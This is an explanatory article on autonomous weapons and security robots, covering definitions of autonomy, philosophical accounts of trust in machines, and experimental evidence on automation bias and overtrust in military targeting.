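# Trust, deception and moral agency in autonomous weapons and security robots

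## What are autonomous weapons, and what does trusting one mean?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Navies have used such weapons since about 1980, mostly guns that shoot down incoming missiles. More recently, some cheap drones used in the war in Ukraine can continue an attack after losing contact with their pilots. Security robots are related machines that watch borders, buildings or car parks, and a few are armed. Soldiers, lawyers, engineers and philosophers disagree about what "autonomous" covers, what it would mean to trust a machine, and whether anyone should trust these machines to use force.

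### Where the line falls

The most widely quoted definition is American. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the Pentagon's policy directive on the subject, an autonomous weapon is one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". (The 2012 version had "human operator"; Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the word "human" had gone.)

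A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in this sense, even if it flies itself from one waypoint to the next, because people pick its targets. The crew of an American MQ-9 Reaper sit at a ground station, watch video from the aircraft, choose a target and release the weapon.

With a decision-support system, software recommends targets or actions and a person decides whether to attack. Such tools are common. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way, and that a congressional watchdog surveyed officials from ten of them and found tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. If the operator approves every recommendation without reviewing it, however, the system differs little from an autonomous weapon. This is a real possibility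 because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it or against one's own evidence.

The Congressional Research Service notes that there is no agreed international definition of autonomous weapons, and the choice of definition affects even basic questions, such as whether they exist yet. *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (Krause, 2021) quotes the British Ministry of Defence's definition, which requires an autonomous system to be "capable of understanding high-level intent and direction" and able to choose among courses of action without depending on human oversight. Hardly any weapon meets this standard, and NATO took the view in 2016 that truly autonomous complex systems did not yet exist, although by the American standard autonomous weapons had existed for decades.

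Krause prefers to treat autonomy as a matter of degree, and borrows from earlier work a distinction between self-sufficiency (how much a machine can do without help) and self-directedness (how much it may do without oversight). A commander who gives a capable machine too little freedom wastes its capability, while giving an incapable machine a lot of freedom may lead people to trust it more than they should. A machine with plenty of both can still do enormous damage if it malfunctions.

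### In, on and out of the loop

Most discussion sorts weapons by where the human stands in relation to the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target.

With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has selected. The Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition, a small drone that can circle over an area before it dives into a target and explodes. In earlier versions, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, operators did most of the flying and gave up control only at the final dive, and the onboard guidance could keep following the chosen target even if the data link failed. The Pentagon calls weapons that work this way semi-autonomous.

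With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The standard example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy began fitting to its ships in 1980. In automatic mode it searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and fires, because a missile skimming the waves leaves a crew too little time to approve each shot. The Patriot air-defence system, also from the 1980s, has an automatic mode for much the same reason. Under US policy, operator-supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attack do not need the special senior approval that other autonomous weapons need, provided that their targets are objects. The U.S. Department of Defense stated this limit in the 2012 text, which allowed such use "with the exception of selecting humans as targets".

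With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises the choice of target after launch. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, flies over an area, detects an enemy radar by its emissions and dives on it. Its operators decide where to send it and what type of target it looks for, but no one chooses the particular radar. Just Security calls it "arguably" autonomous under the American definition, but the "arguably" seems unnecessary, because a general class of targets does not count as selected by an operator under the directive.

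Weapons that could do more than their owners let them are harder to classify. Anduril, an American defence company, makes a drone called the Altius that can find and track targets by itself. The company markets it as having an operator on the loop, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final call on each attack, which puts the human in the loop. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can" select targets, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that "is intended to" attack only what an operator has selected. A drone that can select targets itself but is intended to attack only those an operator has selected arguably fits both definitions.

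Changes on the battlefield also make the directive hard to apply. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, which counts as a selected target group under the directive. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, the directive does not make clear whether a human selected those targets.

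Reports from wars are even less clear. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia's V2U drone, in use since February 2025, can find, choose and attack targets without an operator. This may be true, but the claim comes from Russia's opponent in the war.

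The American directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that American diplomats have described as deliberately flexible. It does not require a human in the loop, although officials sometimes talk as if it did. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase appeared nowhere in the department's policy. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a defence official told reporters in 2026 that the directive keeps a human operator in the loop. That is hard to reconcile with a document that sets out how to get an autonomous weapon approved. Campaigners and many governments prefer "meaningful human control", which means enough human understanding of and influence over a weapon's use for the attack to count as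 a human decision. The exact content of that standard is also unsettled.

Fixed armed sentries raise the same questions. Samsung's defence arm built the SGR-A1, a machine gun with cameras, for South Korea's border with the North. It can detect a person and issue a challenge, but published accounts differ on whether it could also fire without a soldier's approval. Along the Gaza fence, Israel has installed remotely operated guns that soldiers aim and fire from a control room. Civilian guard robots mostly carry no weapon. Knightscope's K5, a wheeled robot that patrols American shopping centres and car parks, has cameras and sensors and calls for a human guard when something looks wrong. It can still hurt people. In 2016, one ran into a toddler in California.

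### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a willingness to depend on another for something that matters, while exposed to harm if it fails. Psychologists use much the same definition, as Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, report. Philosophers usually add that trust has three parts: a truster, a trusted party and a task. A ship's crew might trust the Phalanx to stop a missile and not trust it to leave a friendly helicopter alone. "Do you trust the gun?" has no answer until someone says what for. (A minority, whose arguments the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* sets out, think that trusting someone with no task in mind is more basic. An infant trusts its mother that way. The view has less going for it where weapons are concerned.)

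Many philosophers hold that trust is more than reliance. If a shelf you rely on to hold a vase collapses, you are disappointed, but it would be odd to feel betrayed. Annette Baier argues that trusting someone also involves counting on their goodwill towards you. For Katherine Hawley, trust instead requires that the other person has made a commitment. A gun has no goodwill and makes no commitments, so on either account a crew can rely on a Phalanx but cannot trust it. Some philosophers therefore call talk of trust in AI a plain mistake. Everett and colleagues reply that even if the philosophers are right about the concept, people do treat AI systems as things they can trust. They cite a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This is evidence about people's attitudes, but it doesn't settle whether those attitudes make sense.

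Trustworthiness, by contrast, consists of the properties of the trusted party that warrant trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. A crew may switch off a sound weapon because it frightens them, or trust a faulty one. People's behaviour can also differ from the trust they report. Everett and colleagues describe another preprint in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but shifted their judgements about equally after advice from either. So a soldier who says he distrusts a targeting system may still go along with it. Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches what a system can do, overtrust when it exceeds that level and undertrust when it falls short.

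The phrase "trusted autonomy" came out of defence research, though it is hard to say who used it first. *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy* (Abbass, Scholz and Reid, 2018) is something like a textbook on the subject. Scholz and Reid worked for Australia's defence science agency, and Hussein Abbass was an academic in Canberra. Their edited volume combines general theory of artificial intelligence with chapters on military cyber security and on command and control. The editors write that autonomy requires persistence as well as agency and action, so an agent whose first action destroys it would not demonstrate autonomy. This requirement is awkward to apply to a drone that blows itself up on its target. In a chapter on trustworthiness, S. Kate Devitt divides trust into competence and integrity. A later British research programme used the word "trustworthy" in its title, and its coordinating hub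 set out to support systems "trustworthy in principle and trusted in practice", a phrase that separates the machine's properties from people's attitudes.

### Four facets of trust

Devitt's division resembles one that the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman reached by experiment. They started with 62 words that dictionaries, earlier studies and other questionnaires connect with trust, and asked people online whether each word had more to do with trusting someone's capacity or with trusting them personally. They then cut the list to 32 words and later to 16, which fall into four facets and two larger groups. The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) lists all 16, and the table shows two for each facet.

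| Facet | Group | Two of its words |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Performance trust | consistent, predictable |
| Capable | Performance trust | competent, skilled |
| Sincere | Moral trust | candid, genuine |
| Ethical | Moral trust | principled, respectable |

Ullman and Malle, in *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, tested whether people gain and lose trust along these facets separately. Their study had 798 participants and 32 conditions, which combined four scenarios, the four facets and a change for better or worse. They present the results as evidence that the facets are distinct. Participants in such studies typically read a sentence about a robot's behaviour, rate their trust, read something new about the robot and rate it again. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) warns that a scale tested this way may not work when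 people deal with actual robots. A later version of the scale adds benevolence as a fifth facet and keeps the split between performance and morality, the distinction that matters most for weapons.

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) compares two drones. The first finds and hits every vehicle it is sent against but takes no account of nearby civilians. It is capable and reliable, but that doesn't establish whether it is ethical. The second strikes less often because its designers made it hold back near civilians. It could deserve more moral trust even though it looks worse on a test range. Wood concludes that it makes no sense to rank the two on a single scale of trustworthiness. He adds that a peacekeeping force and an army fighting another army might reasonably reach opposite verdicts on the same drone.

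Some of this depends on how one describes the task. If the task is to "destroy enemy vehicles when the law allows it", then the first drone's failing is one of performance. That seems right, and it is a good reason to state the task in full before saying that one trusts a weapon. But a person has to write the task, and leaving civilians out of it is a moral failing as well as a technical one.

The law of war requires judgments that the drone does not make. Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives, and a drone that hits only enemy vehicles may comply with it. Proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A drone that takes no account of civilians cannot apply that test, so a person would have to apply it beforehand, and more civilians may enter the street before the drone attacks. Fighters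 who have surrendered, been captured, or been too badly wounded to fight are *hors de combat*, out of the fight, and nobody may attack them. If a vehicle's crew climb out with their hands up, a drone that can recognise only vehicles cannot detect the surrender.

The sincere facet of trust applies to weapons because machines can deceive. Deception here means a false communication that tends to benefit the one who makes it, whether or not anyone intends it. A decoy transmitter that imitates a radar is an example. Armies may lawfully use decoys and camouflage as ruses of war, but they may not kill by faking a surrender, which is perfidy.

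A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for what it does. Hardly anyone claims that existing weapons are moral agents. Everett and colleagues argue that moral trust doesn't require them to be, since people can judge a machine as if it were a moral agent whether or not it is one. Wood argues that safeguards in a weapon can show that the people who deploy it, rather than the weapon itself, are sincere in their respect for the laws of war.

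## Can a soldier or a civilian rightly trust a weapon that chooses its targets?

Soldiers usually have good reason to trust their equipment and one another. In *Trust but Verify* (2018), Heather Roff, who studies the ethics of military technology, and David Danks, a philosopher and psychologist, argue that neither kind of reason applies to a truly autonomous weapon. They also argue that armies' current methods of buying weapons and training people cannot give soldiers another reason to trust it. Civilians who live where such a weapon operates have even less reason to trust it, and the philosopher Thomas Simpson has argued that an army of robots could not win them over.

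### Equipment and comrades

In the slides for the talk *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Roff and Danks distinguish thin trust from thick trust. Thin trust means knowing what something will do because it has behaved predictably and reliably before, so it works only in familiar kinds of situation. Thick trust means knowing why someone acts as they do. This carries over to new situations, because you can work out what a person with those reasons would do there.

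A soldier needs only thin trust in a rifle. Springs and gas pressure explain why it fires, and the soldier can leave those to the armourer. He needs more trust in his comrades, because battle keeps producing situations that nobody trained for, and he has to guess what the rest of the squad will do. He can often guess right because he knows roughly what they want and what they think is going on.

An autonomous weapon fits neither case. Roff and Danks mean one that can also recognise that its situation has changed and make plans beyond its immediate task. They thought such weapons would probably exist in the near future. Thin trust fails because the weapon may do something new even in a familiar situation, which makes its record a poor guide to what it will do. Thick trust fails because the weapon has no human beliefs or desires, and soldiers are unlikely to know what it has instead. More autonomy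 therefore leads, paradoxically, to less trust, at least for near-future weapons and under present training methods.

The argument does not apply to many existing weapons. The Phalanx responds in much the same way every time to a narrow class of objects, so a ship's crew can trust it in a thin sense. The Harpy is a harder case because, although it may dive on enemy radars very reliably, its operators can't be sure what will be near the radar. They can therefore predict its behaviour better than the results.

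Autonomy undermines trust mostly when it extends to choosing targets, so "more autonomy, less trust" is also too broad a claim. In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks imagines telling a robot to clear a room of hostile forces without knowing how it will move through the room or whom it will treat as hostile. Not knowing whom it will shoot matters a great deal, but its path hardly matters if it does the job properly. Similarly, a drone that plots its own course around a jammer takes a less predictable route but arrives more reliably.

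Another objection, from Wood, is that we trust people without seeing into their minds, so trust cannot require transparency. That seems right, but Roff and Danks's argument requires something weaker than transparency. A soldier can guess at another soldier's reasons because they share a language and training and both get tired and frightened, and if in doubt he can ask. A machine that learned to recognise tanks from thousands of pictures may rely on features that no person would notice.

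One difficulty with Roff and Danks's position is that in their paper they ask soldiers to understand the weapon's "values, beliefs, and dispositions", while the slides say that it does not have beliefs of the human kind. Danks suggests a solution in the interview, where he says that one needs to know what the system prioritises and which actions it can take. Engineers could write this down for some designs, but if the system learned its priorities from data, even the engineers may not know them.

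### Three remedies

Roff and Danks suggest three changes, and suspect that an army would need all of them.

One option is a specialist handler, who would come to know the machine as a dog handler knows a dog. The rest of the squad would then have to trust the handler, which soldiers know how to do, rather than understand the weapon. This looks workable for a robot that walks beside the squad, but less so for a loitering munition that searches for targets out of sight. Danks warns in the interview that nobody may be able to recall such a weapon after launch, and that an off switch would give the enemy something to attack. He therefore wants a person to decide beforehand whether to launch it at all. A good handler would improve that decision, but only to the extent that conditions at launch resemble those the weapon meets later.

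Another remedy is for the whole unit to train with the machine, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. Familiarity seems to matter. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) cites a survey in which the controllers who direct air strikes for ground troops tended to prefer crewed aircraft to drones. Others in the military countered that personnel were learning to trust the drones. Those drones had human pilots, though, so the troops were partly learning to trust people. Joint training with an autonomous weapon gives a squad a longer record of its behaviour, and so better grounds for thin trust. But Roff and Danks themselves complained that no training covers every situation. Recruits get round this because they learn one another's reasons as they train. Unless the squad also learns what the machine prioritises, exercises won't solve this problem and may make the squad overconfident.

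The last remedy is to change how armies develop and buy these weapons, so that everyone involved understands them and their uses. This is probably the most useful proposal, because it could change the weapons as well as the people around them. An army could refuse a weapon whose priorities the makers cannot state. It could also demand a list of the conditions in which the weapon works and fails, which Danks thinks developers ought to give users anyway. But he says engineers are very good at building systems that work in a particular context and not necessarily good at building ones that notice when the context has changed. The list would be of little use if neither the weapon nor its operator could tell when the weapon was outside the conditions in which it works.

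The organisation that buys the weapon has to change as well. Roff told the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, that even the best robot won't work as its designers intended unless the organisation has prepared its culture and trained its operators. *Trust in AI*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, likewise argues that sound data and interpretable outputs are not enough without changes in command structures, culture and leadership.

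A better acquisition process would often succeed by limiting what the weapon could do. A drone that attacks only armoured vehicles, inside a marked area, for twenty minutes, requires little thick trust because it makes few decisions. Such limits answer Roff and Danks, but they remove much of the autonomy that made the weapon attractive.

### Handlers and dogs

Wood extends the idea of a handler to AI systems in general, proposing that people stop seeing themselves as users of opaque systems and act as their handlers, as soldiers do with combat dogs. Some writers liken autonomous weapons to child soldiers, but Wood rejects the comparison because children in war are too unpredictable and the wrong of using them taints the discussion. Military writers increasingly prefer the centaur, half man and half horse. Wood objects that a centaur is a single creature, so the image hides the possibility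 that the machine will do something its human partner never intended. He prefers the comparison with a dog because a dog is separate from its handler, can do complicated work and sometimes disobeys.

The lesson he draws from dogs is that trust comes from familiarity more than from technical knowledge. Owners often trust a pet more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do. Tank commanders can feel that something is off in their vehicle before they can say what. So Wood wants handlers present from the training stage onwards. They should know what data the system learns from, see the mistakes it makes and try to trick or break it. In the field they would decide when to let it loose, and would have to halt a strike that endangered civilians too much, even if an officer had ordered the mission. Afterwards they would help technicians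 find faults and have a say in any retraining. (Wood also holds the handler responsible for the machine's mistakes, which is a separate dispute.)

He acknowledges that the comparison fails in some ways. A panicking dog can hurt a few people, but a fault in networked weapons can spread across a whole fleet. Dogs go wrong through fear or frenzy, whereas machines fail because of programming errors, electronic attack or bad training data, which an enemy may have planted. A machine's mistake may also point to a defect in every copy, while a dog's usually has to do with the particular moment. Finally, dogs can be sincere with their handlers, and it is unclear what sincerity in an AI system would be.

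Soldiers can also become attached to robots. Wood repeats a news report about a bomb-disposal soldier who brought a wrecked robot to the repair shop in tears and asked whether the staff could put "Scooby-Doo" back together. Another soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. Armies buy these robots partly so that they can lose machines instead of people. Wood suggests pairing each handler with the software, which an army can move from one robot body to another, so that the handler can accept losing the body.

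A further difference seems more damaging: software may give its handler no sign that it is making a mistake. A dog handler can read a dog's ears and posture, and a failing engine often sounds wrong, but software that mistakes a tractor for a tank need not run any differently from software that gets it right. Handlers could still learn that the system does badly in fog or among farm machinery. That would be useful, but it is knowledge of the system's record, so it supports only thin trust. Wood himself says that people who know a system well also know that they cannot be sure of it in new surroundings.

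He offers the whole approach as a sketch, and says that only research on actual teams could settle whether the machine's explanations would improve a handler's instincts or weaken them. For now, the best argument for handlers is that they would know better than other soldiers when to leave the weapon switched off.

### Civilians and robot forces

Civilians do not choose the weapon or train with it, and no handler stands beside them. Simpson argued in 2011 that their trust matters militarily, because an army fighting insurgents who hide among a population cannot win without that population's trust, its "hearts and minds". (Whether hearts and minds decide such wars is disputed.) Another philosopher, Robert Sparrow, had made a similar point in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems* (2010), calling the Predator, an armed American drone, "precisely the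 wrong weapon" for winning over Afghans.

Simpson argues that villagers need to trust soldiers in a way that goes beyond predicting what they will do. The villagers expect the soldiers to take them into account and would feel betrayed if the soldiers did not. He thinks this expectation usually rests on good character, which requires at least a stable sense of what is valuable and the competence to act sensibly on it. Robots, he argues, have no character. They follow rules, and following rules rigidly leads to results that we would call failures of judgement in a person, so trusting robots would be irrational.

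If engineers did build robots that acted from good motives, people would start to care about them and hold them morally responsible. Sending these robots to war would then be no better morally than sending human soldiers, so that reason for using robots would disappear.

Simpson also argues that sending robots shows little commitment. Robots are expendable, so a government that sends them has little to lose by giving up and going home, and villagers who sided with it would then face the insurgents alone. A government that risks its own soldiers gives some evidence that it means to stay. Simpson finds this conclusion a relief, because the human toll of war helps to keep it a last resort. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) nevertheless defends killer robots as morally permissible, and Simpson isn't calling for a ban.

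A critic replied in *Ethics and Information Technology* in 2019 that good character is the wrong thing to look for. Civilians can hardly tell whether a foreign soldier behaves well out of character or out of fear of punishment. They may not even want good character, since a conscientious soldier might hesitate when a villager expects him to shoot insurgents on sight. Most trust requires less. You trust your regular mechanic because he is competent and has taken on the job, and you would feel betrayed if he did it badly. People might trust a robot to do a job in the same way, even if it lacked the moral standing of a human being. The critic added that people readily treat machines as social partners. Users confided in ELIZA, an early chatbot that mostly repeated their own phrases back to them.

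The critic is right about character and seems to have escaped the dilemma too, because moral standing plausibly comes in degrees. A military dog has some loyalty and its death matters, yet an army may still send it into a building ahead of a soldier. The example of the mechanic helps less than the critic supposes. A mechanic knows that you depend on him and could lose your business and his reputation, whereas a robot has nothing to lose. Villagers would have to trust the army behind the robot to set the targets well and to discipline anyone who misused the machines. ELIZA is evidence that people do trust machines, which few doubt, but not that they are right to. The critic comes close to conceding this by allowing that trust in a robot could be rational, given how little civilians know, and still be unwise.

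Much therefore depends on commitment. The critic says that sending robots could equally well signal a commitment to stay, because a war without military deaths puts less pressure on a government to withdraw. If robots were better at some of the work, refusing to send them might even look like indifference to the villagers. These are guesses, as are Simpson's, and the critic acknowledges that only empirical work could settle the question.

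The critic has the stronger argument on whether civilians could ever rationally trust a robot force. Simpson still gives the safer advice to an actual army, because villagers have few ways to learn how a robot behaves except by living under it, and they cannot usefully ask it what it is doing or plead with it. Both arguments concern forces made up almost entirely of robots, and a patrol that included people who could answer questions would avoid much of the difficulty.

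"Trust" is also probably the wrong word for what an army would get by patrolling a valley with armed robots. Villagers who cannot leave may depend on the robots unwillingly, and if they keep quiet and cooperate, they may do so out of fear.

### Objections to the word "trust"

Philosophers who regard trust in a machine as a category mistake would reject all these arguments. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan 2020) examines the main accounts of trust. Affective accounts require the trusted party to have emotional states, and normative accounts require it to be answerable for its actions, but AI meets neither requirement. AI does satisfy the rational account, but Ryan says this account describes reliance, not trust. He thinks calling machines trustworthy undermines trust between people and diverts responsibility from those who develop and use the machines.

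Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, defines trust as a relationship between peers and argues that AI is no one's peer. She says we should build AI for accountability, so that we know who is at fault, and then we won't need trust. Lawyers also tend to avoid the word "trust". McFarland observes in *Reconciling Trust and Control* that legal discussions mostly concern whether people can control the system.

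Replacing Roff and Danks's term "thin trust" with "reliance" does not solve the soldier's problem, because an adaptive weapon's record is still a poor guide to what it will do next. Accountability may make manufacturers and commanders more careful, but knowing whom to blame afterwards is little help to someone in the weapon's line of fire.

These critics have a stronger case about where trust should go. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) answers the category objection by separating reliance on a technology from trust in its supplier. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses "trust" in a broad sense that includes machines, but grants that the humans who develop a machine are always a third party when someone uses it. For a weapon, the people to trust or distrust would include the manufacturer, the testers and the officer who sends it out. Villagers facing a robot force have to judge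 much the same people.

*Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) raises a political objection to the language of trust. Drawing on American, British and Australian defence documents, it argues that this language eases the adoption of military AI while pushing aside the question of whom armies will use it against, and why. A Pentagon strategy, for example, values trust because it "enables rapid adoption" of new technology. Britain's defence AI strategy says its immediate challenge is to ensure that ethical issues and questions of trust do not impede development. An Australian army diagram ends with "Trusted Autonomy" replacing existing equipment, a label that assumes the new systems will be trusted.

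The documents also contrast their own side's scruples with the enemy's lack of them. Devitt, who worked on Australia's method for ethical military AI, has said the country should be "a strong, powerful, terrifying goodie". Lewis, Marsh and Pitt object to the word "autonomous", which they say lets the military disguise its responsibility for what the weapons do.

*Trusting technology to wage war* is good evidence of how defence ministries write about trust, but weaker evidence of what that writing achieves. It concentrates on documents that talk about trust, and acknowledges that it does not trace any effect on decisions or readers. American documents in the sample also call for calibrated trust, which is sensible engineering advice but unlikely to help sell weapons.

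The complaint about the missing question is harder to answer. Even if a drone passed every test of reliability and restraint, a government could still use it in a war it should not be fighting. The Australian method lists the people who need to trust military AI: operators, commanders, support staff, and the military, government and civilian population "of a nation". Presumably this means the nation that owns the weapon, not the one where it will be used.

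## Do people trust armed machines too much or too little?

People trust armed machines both too much and too little, and the circumstances seem to matter more than the machine. People follow a machine's advice surprisingly often when they are unsure of themselves and cannot check it, even if the advice is worthless. They may ignore it almost entirely when they can see the target, or think they can.

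Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which students or members of the public used a decision-support system to pick out targets on a screen. An autonomous weapon gives its crew no advice to follow, so their trust shows mainly in whether they switch it on and whether they stop it in time. The best-known example is the Patriot air-defence system.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery guarding an airfield in northern Kuwait shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. In early April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), the system had classified both aircraft as enemy missiles.

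In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, asks why Patriots were firing at aircraft at all when the coalition controlled the skies. He says that if the Patriots couldn't tell a plane from a missile, they needed much tighter rules of engagement.

Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Pentagon task force that counted nine missile attacks for the Patriots to counter and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days. As an illustration, if the software had caught all nine attacks and mistaken one sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms. A crew that fired at every alarm would then have been wrong 41 times out of 50. Even though the software would have classified 99.9% of sorties correctly, the crew could have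 had very little reason to trust its alarms.

Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* names automation bias among the crews as a primary contributor to the accidents. It also blames designers who automate every function they can and leave operators to monitor the system and override it, a job that people do badly. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) adds that established practice in the Patriot units favoured the automatic settings. According to Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), the inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found faults in the identification logic, the procedures and the equipment.

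It is hard to say how much of this was bias. Brookings judges that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the Tornado's loss, although other systems might have prevented it. A crew with seconds to decide and little independent information can check very little. Calling the result automation bias puts much of the blame on the crew's psychology, when other people had designed their job.

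### Asking people and watching them

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. Besides the 16-word scale of performance and moral trust, researchers use a 14-item questionnaire that Schaefer designed in 2016. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, point out that people define the words in such questionnaires differently and have different ideas of what a robot is. They study search-and-rescue robots and would like to measure trust during a mission. One possible sign of trust is whether people and robots move in step. Eye-tracking could provide others, such as how long someone's gaze rests on one spot and how far their pupils dilate.

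Studies of military advice mostly use a simpler measure, called the switching rate. A participant identifies a target, receives a recommendation and may then change the answer. The switching rate is the share of answers changed. It measures reliance, which may have causes other than trust, such as deference or a first answer that was only a guess. A high rate does not prove overtrust either, because participants should usually switch when they disagree with an adviser who is better at the task.

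The two measures can give different results, as they did with the AI moral advisers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with civilians of similar age and education. On a trust questionnaire scored from 0 to 1, the cadets averaged 0.61 and the civilians 0.59, but the cadets changed their answers only a little over half as often as the civilians.

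### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how a robot's advice affects people's decisions to kill in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings, each marked with a tick for enemies or a tilde for civilians and shown for 650 milliseconds. One photograph then reappeared without its mark, and participants said which mark it had carried and how confident they were. A robot agreed or disagreed, and participants answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile.

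The robot disagreed at random in half the rounds, regardless of who was right, and participants never learned whether they had hit enemies or civilians. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and warned them that letting enemies go would lead to civilian deaths. The robot's script described it as fallible and left the decision to the participant.

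| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 Americans online |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw reversed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Accuracy if reversals had nothing to do with being right | about 46% | about 45% |

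The last row is calculated from the others. In the first experiment, about 721 of every 1,000 first answers were right. If people had reversed 58.3% of right and wrong answers alike, they would have kept 301 right answers and corrected 163 wrong ones, for a score of about 46%. They actually scored 53.8%, which suggests they used some judgement, reversing roughly 72% of their wrong answers and 53% of their right ones. That score is still only slightly better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. These estimates assume that first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot then disagreed.

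In the second experiment, people scored 41.3%, below the 45% they would have scored by reversing their answers indiscriminately. This suggests that they abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones, but Holbrook and colleagues found the opposite in both experiments using statistical models. The published averages don't explain this conflict, so the evidence that people still used their judgement is stronger for the students.

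The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than the same figure on a screen. In the second experiment, people reversed 67.9% of their identifications for a talking humanoid, 68.9% for a talking nonhuman machine, and 65.1% for a machine that displayed its verdict in a text box. They were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so the advice had less effect when it favoured killing.

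Whether this was overtrust depends on the standard. The robot's advice was random, and the participants relied on it more than it deserved. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that they might have inferred from its frequent disagreement that it was faulty, but that would have been difficult, because a robot exactly as accurate as the students, making independent mistakes, would have disagreed in about five rounds out of 12, and this one disagreed in six. People who reversed their answers had also been less sure of them to begin with. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Their mistake was to assume, on almost no evidence, that the robot was competent. Soldiers may well make the same assumption about equipment the army issues them.

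The task did not resemble real targeting, as the researchers say, and they did not recruit soldiers. They also had no human adviser for comparison, so the experiments cannot show that people defer to robots more than they would to a confident stranger.

### Labels that made no difference

Trainee officers in Australia behaved quite differently. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes experiments that their military ethics laboratory, MERLIN, ran in 2024 at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee played a gunner covering a reconnaissance party from 500 metres away and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds each. In some clips, a stranger appeared and eventually produced a rifle or a camera; in others, it was a gun or a phone. The trainee could shoot by clicking a mouse, but had orders to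 fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

The researchers added text labels like those target-recognition software displays, labelling some clips correctly and others wrongly, and left the rest unlabelled. Fifty-four trainees watched clear footage. The labels had no effect, so the researchers darkened and blurred the clips and tested another 27 people.

The labels made no statistically significant difference in either round. With clear footage, trainees decided correctly 78.6% of the time with a correct label, 78.2% with no label and 75.9% with a wrong one.

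The second round is weaker evidence because it had only 27 people. For a person in uniform with a rifle, the statistical model's estimated probability of a correct decision is about 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label. That gap might be due to chance, since it would be odd if wrong labels helped, but it shows how large an effect a sample this small could miss.

The trainees had far more trouble with the camera, which had an unusual shape. The model implies that, with clear footage and a wrong label, they would shoot about two-thirds of the uniformed people holding it. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the trainees hesitated to shoot, because decisions were correct 68.9% of the time for shooting and 96.1% for holding fire. Those percentages fit the other results much better if they show how often the trainees were right when they chose to shoot or hold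 fire, rather than how often they did so when they should have. If so, nearly a third of the people they shot in the clear footage were holding a camera or a phone.

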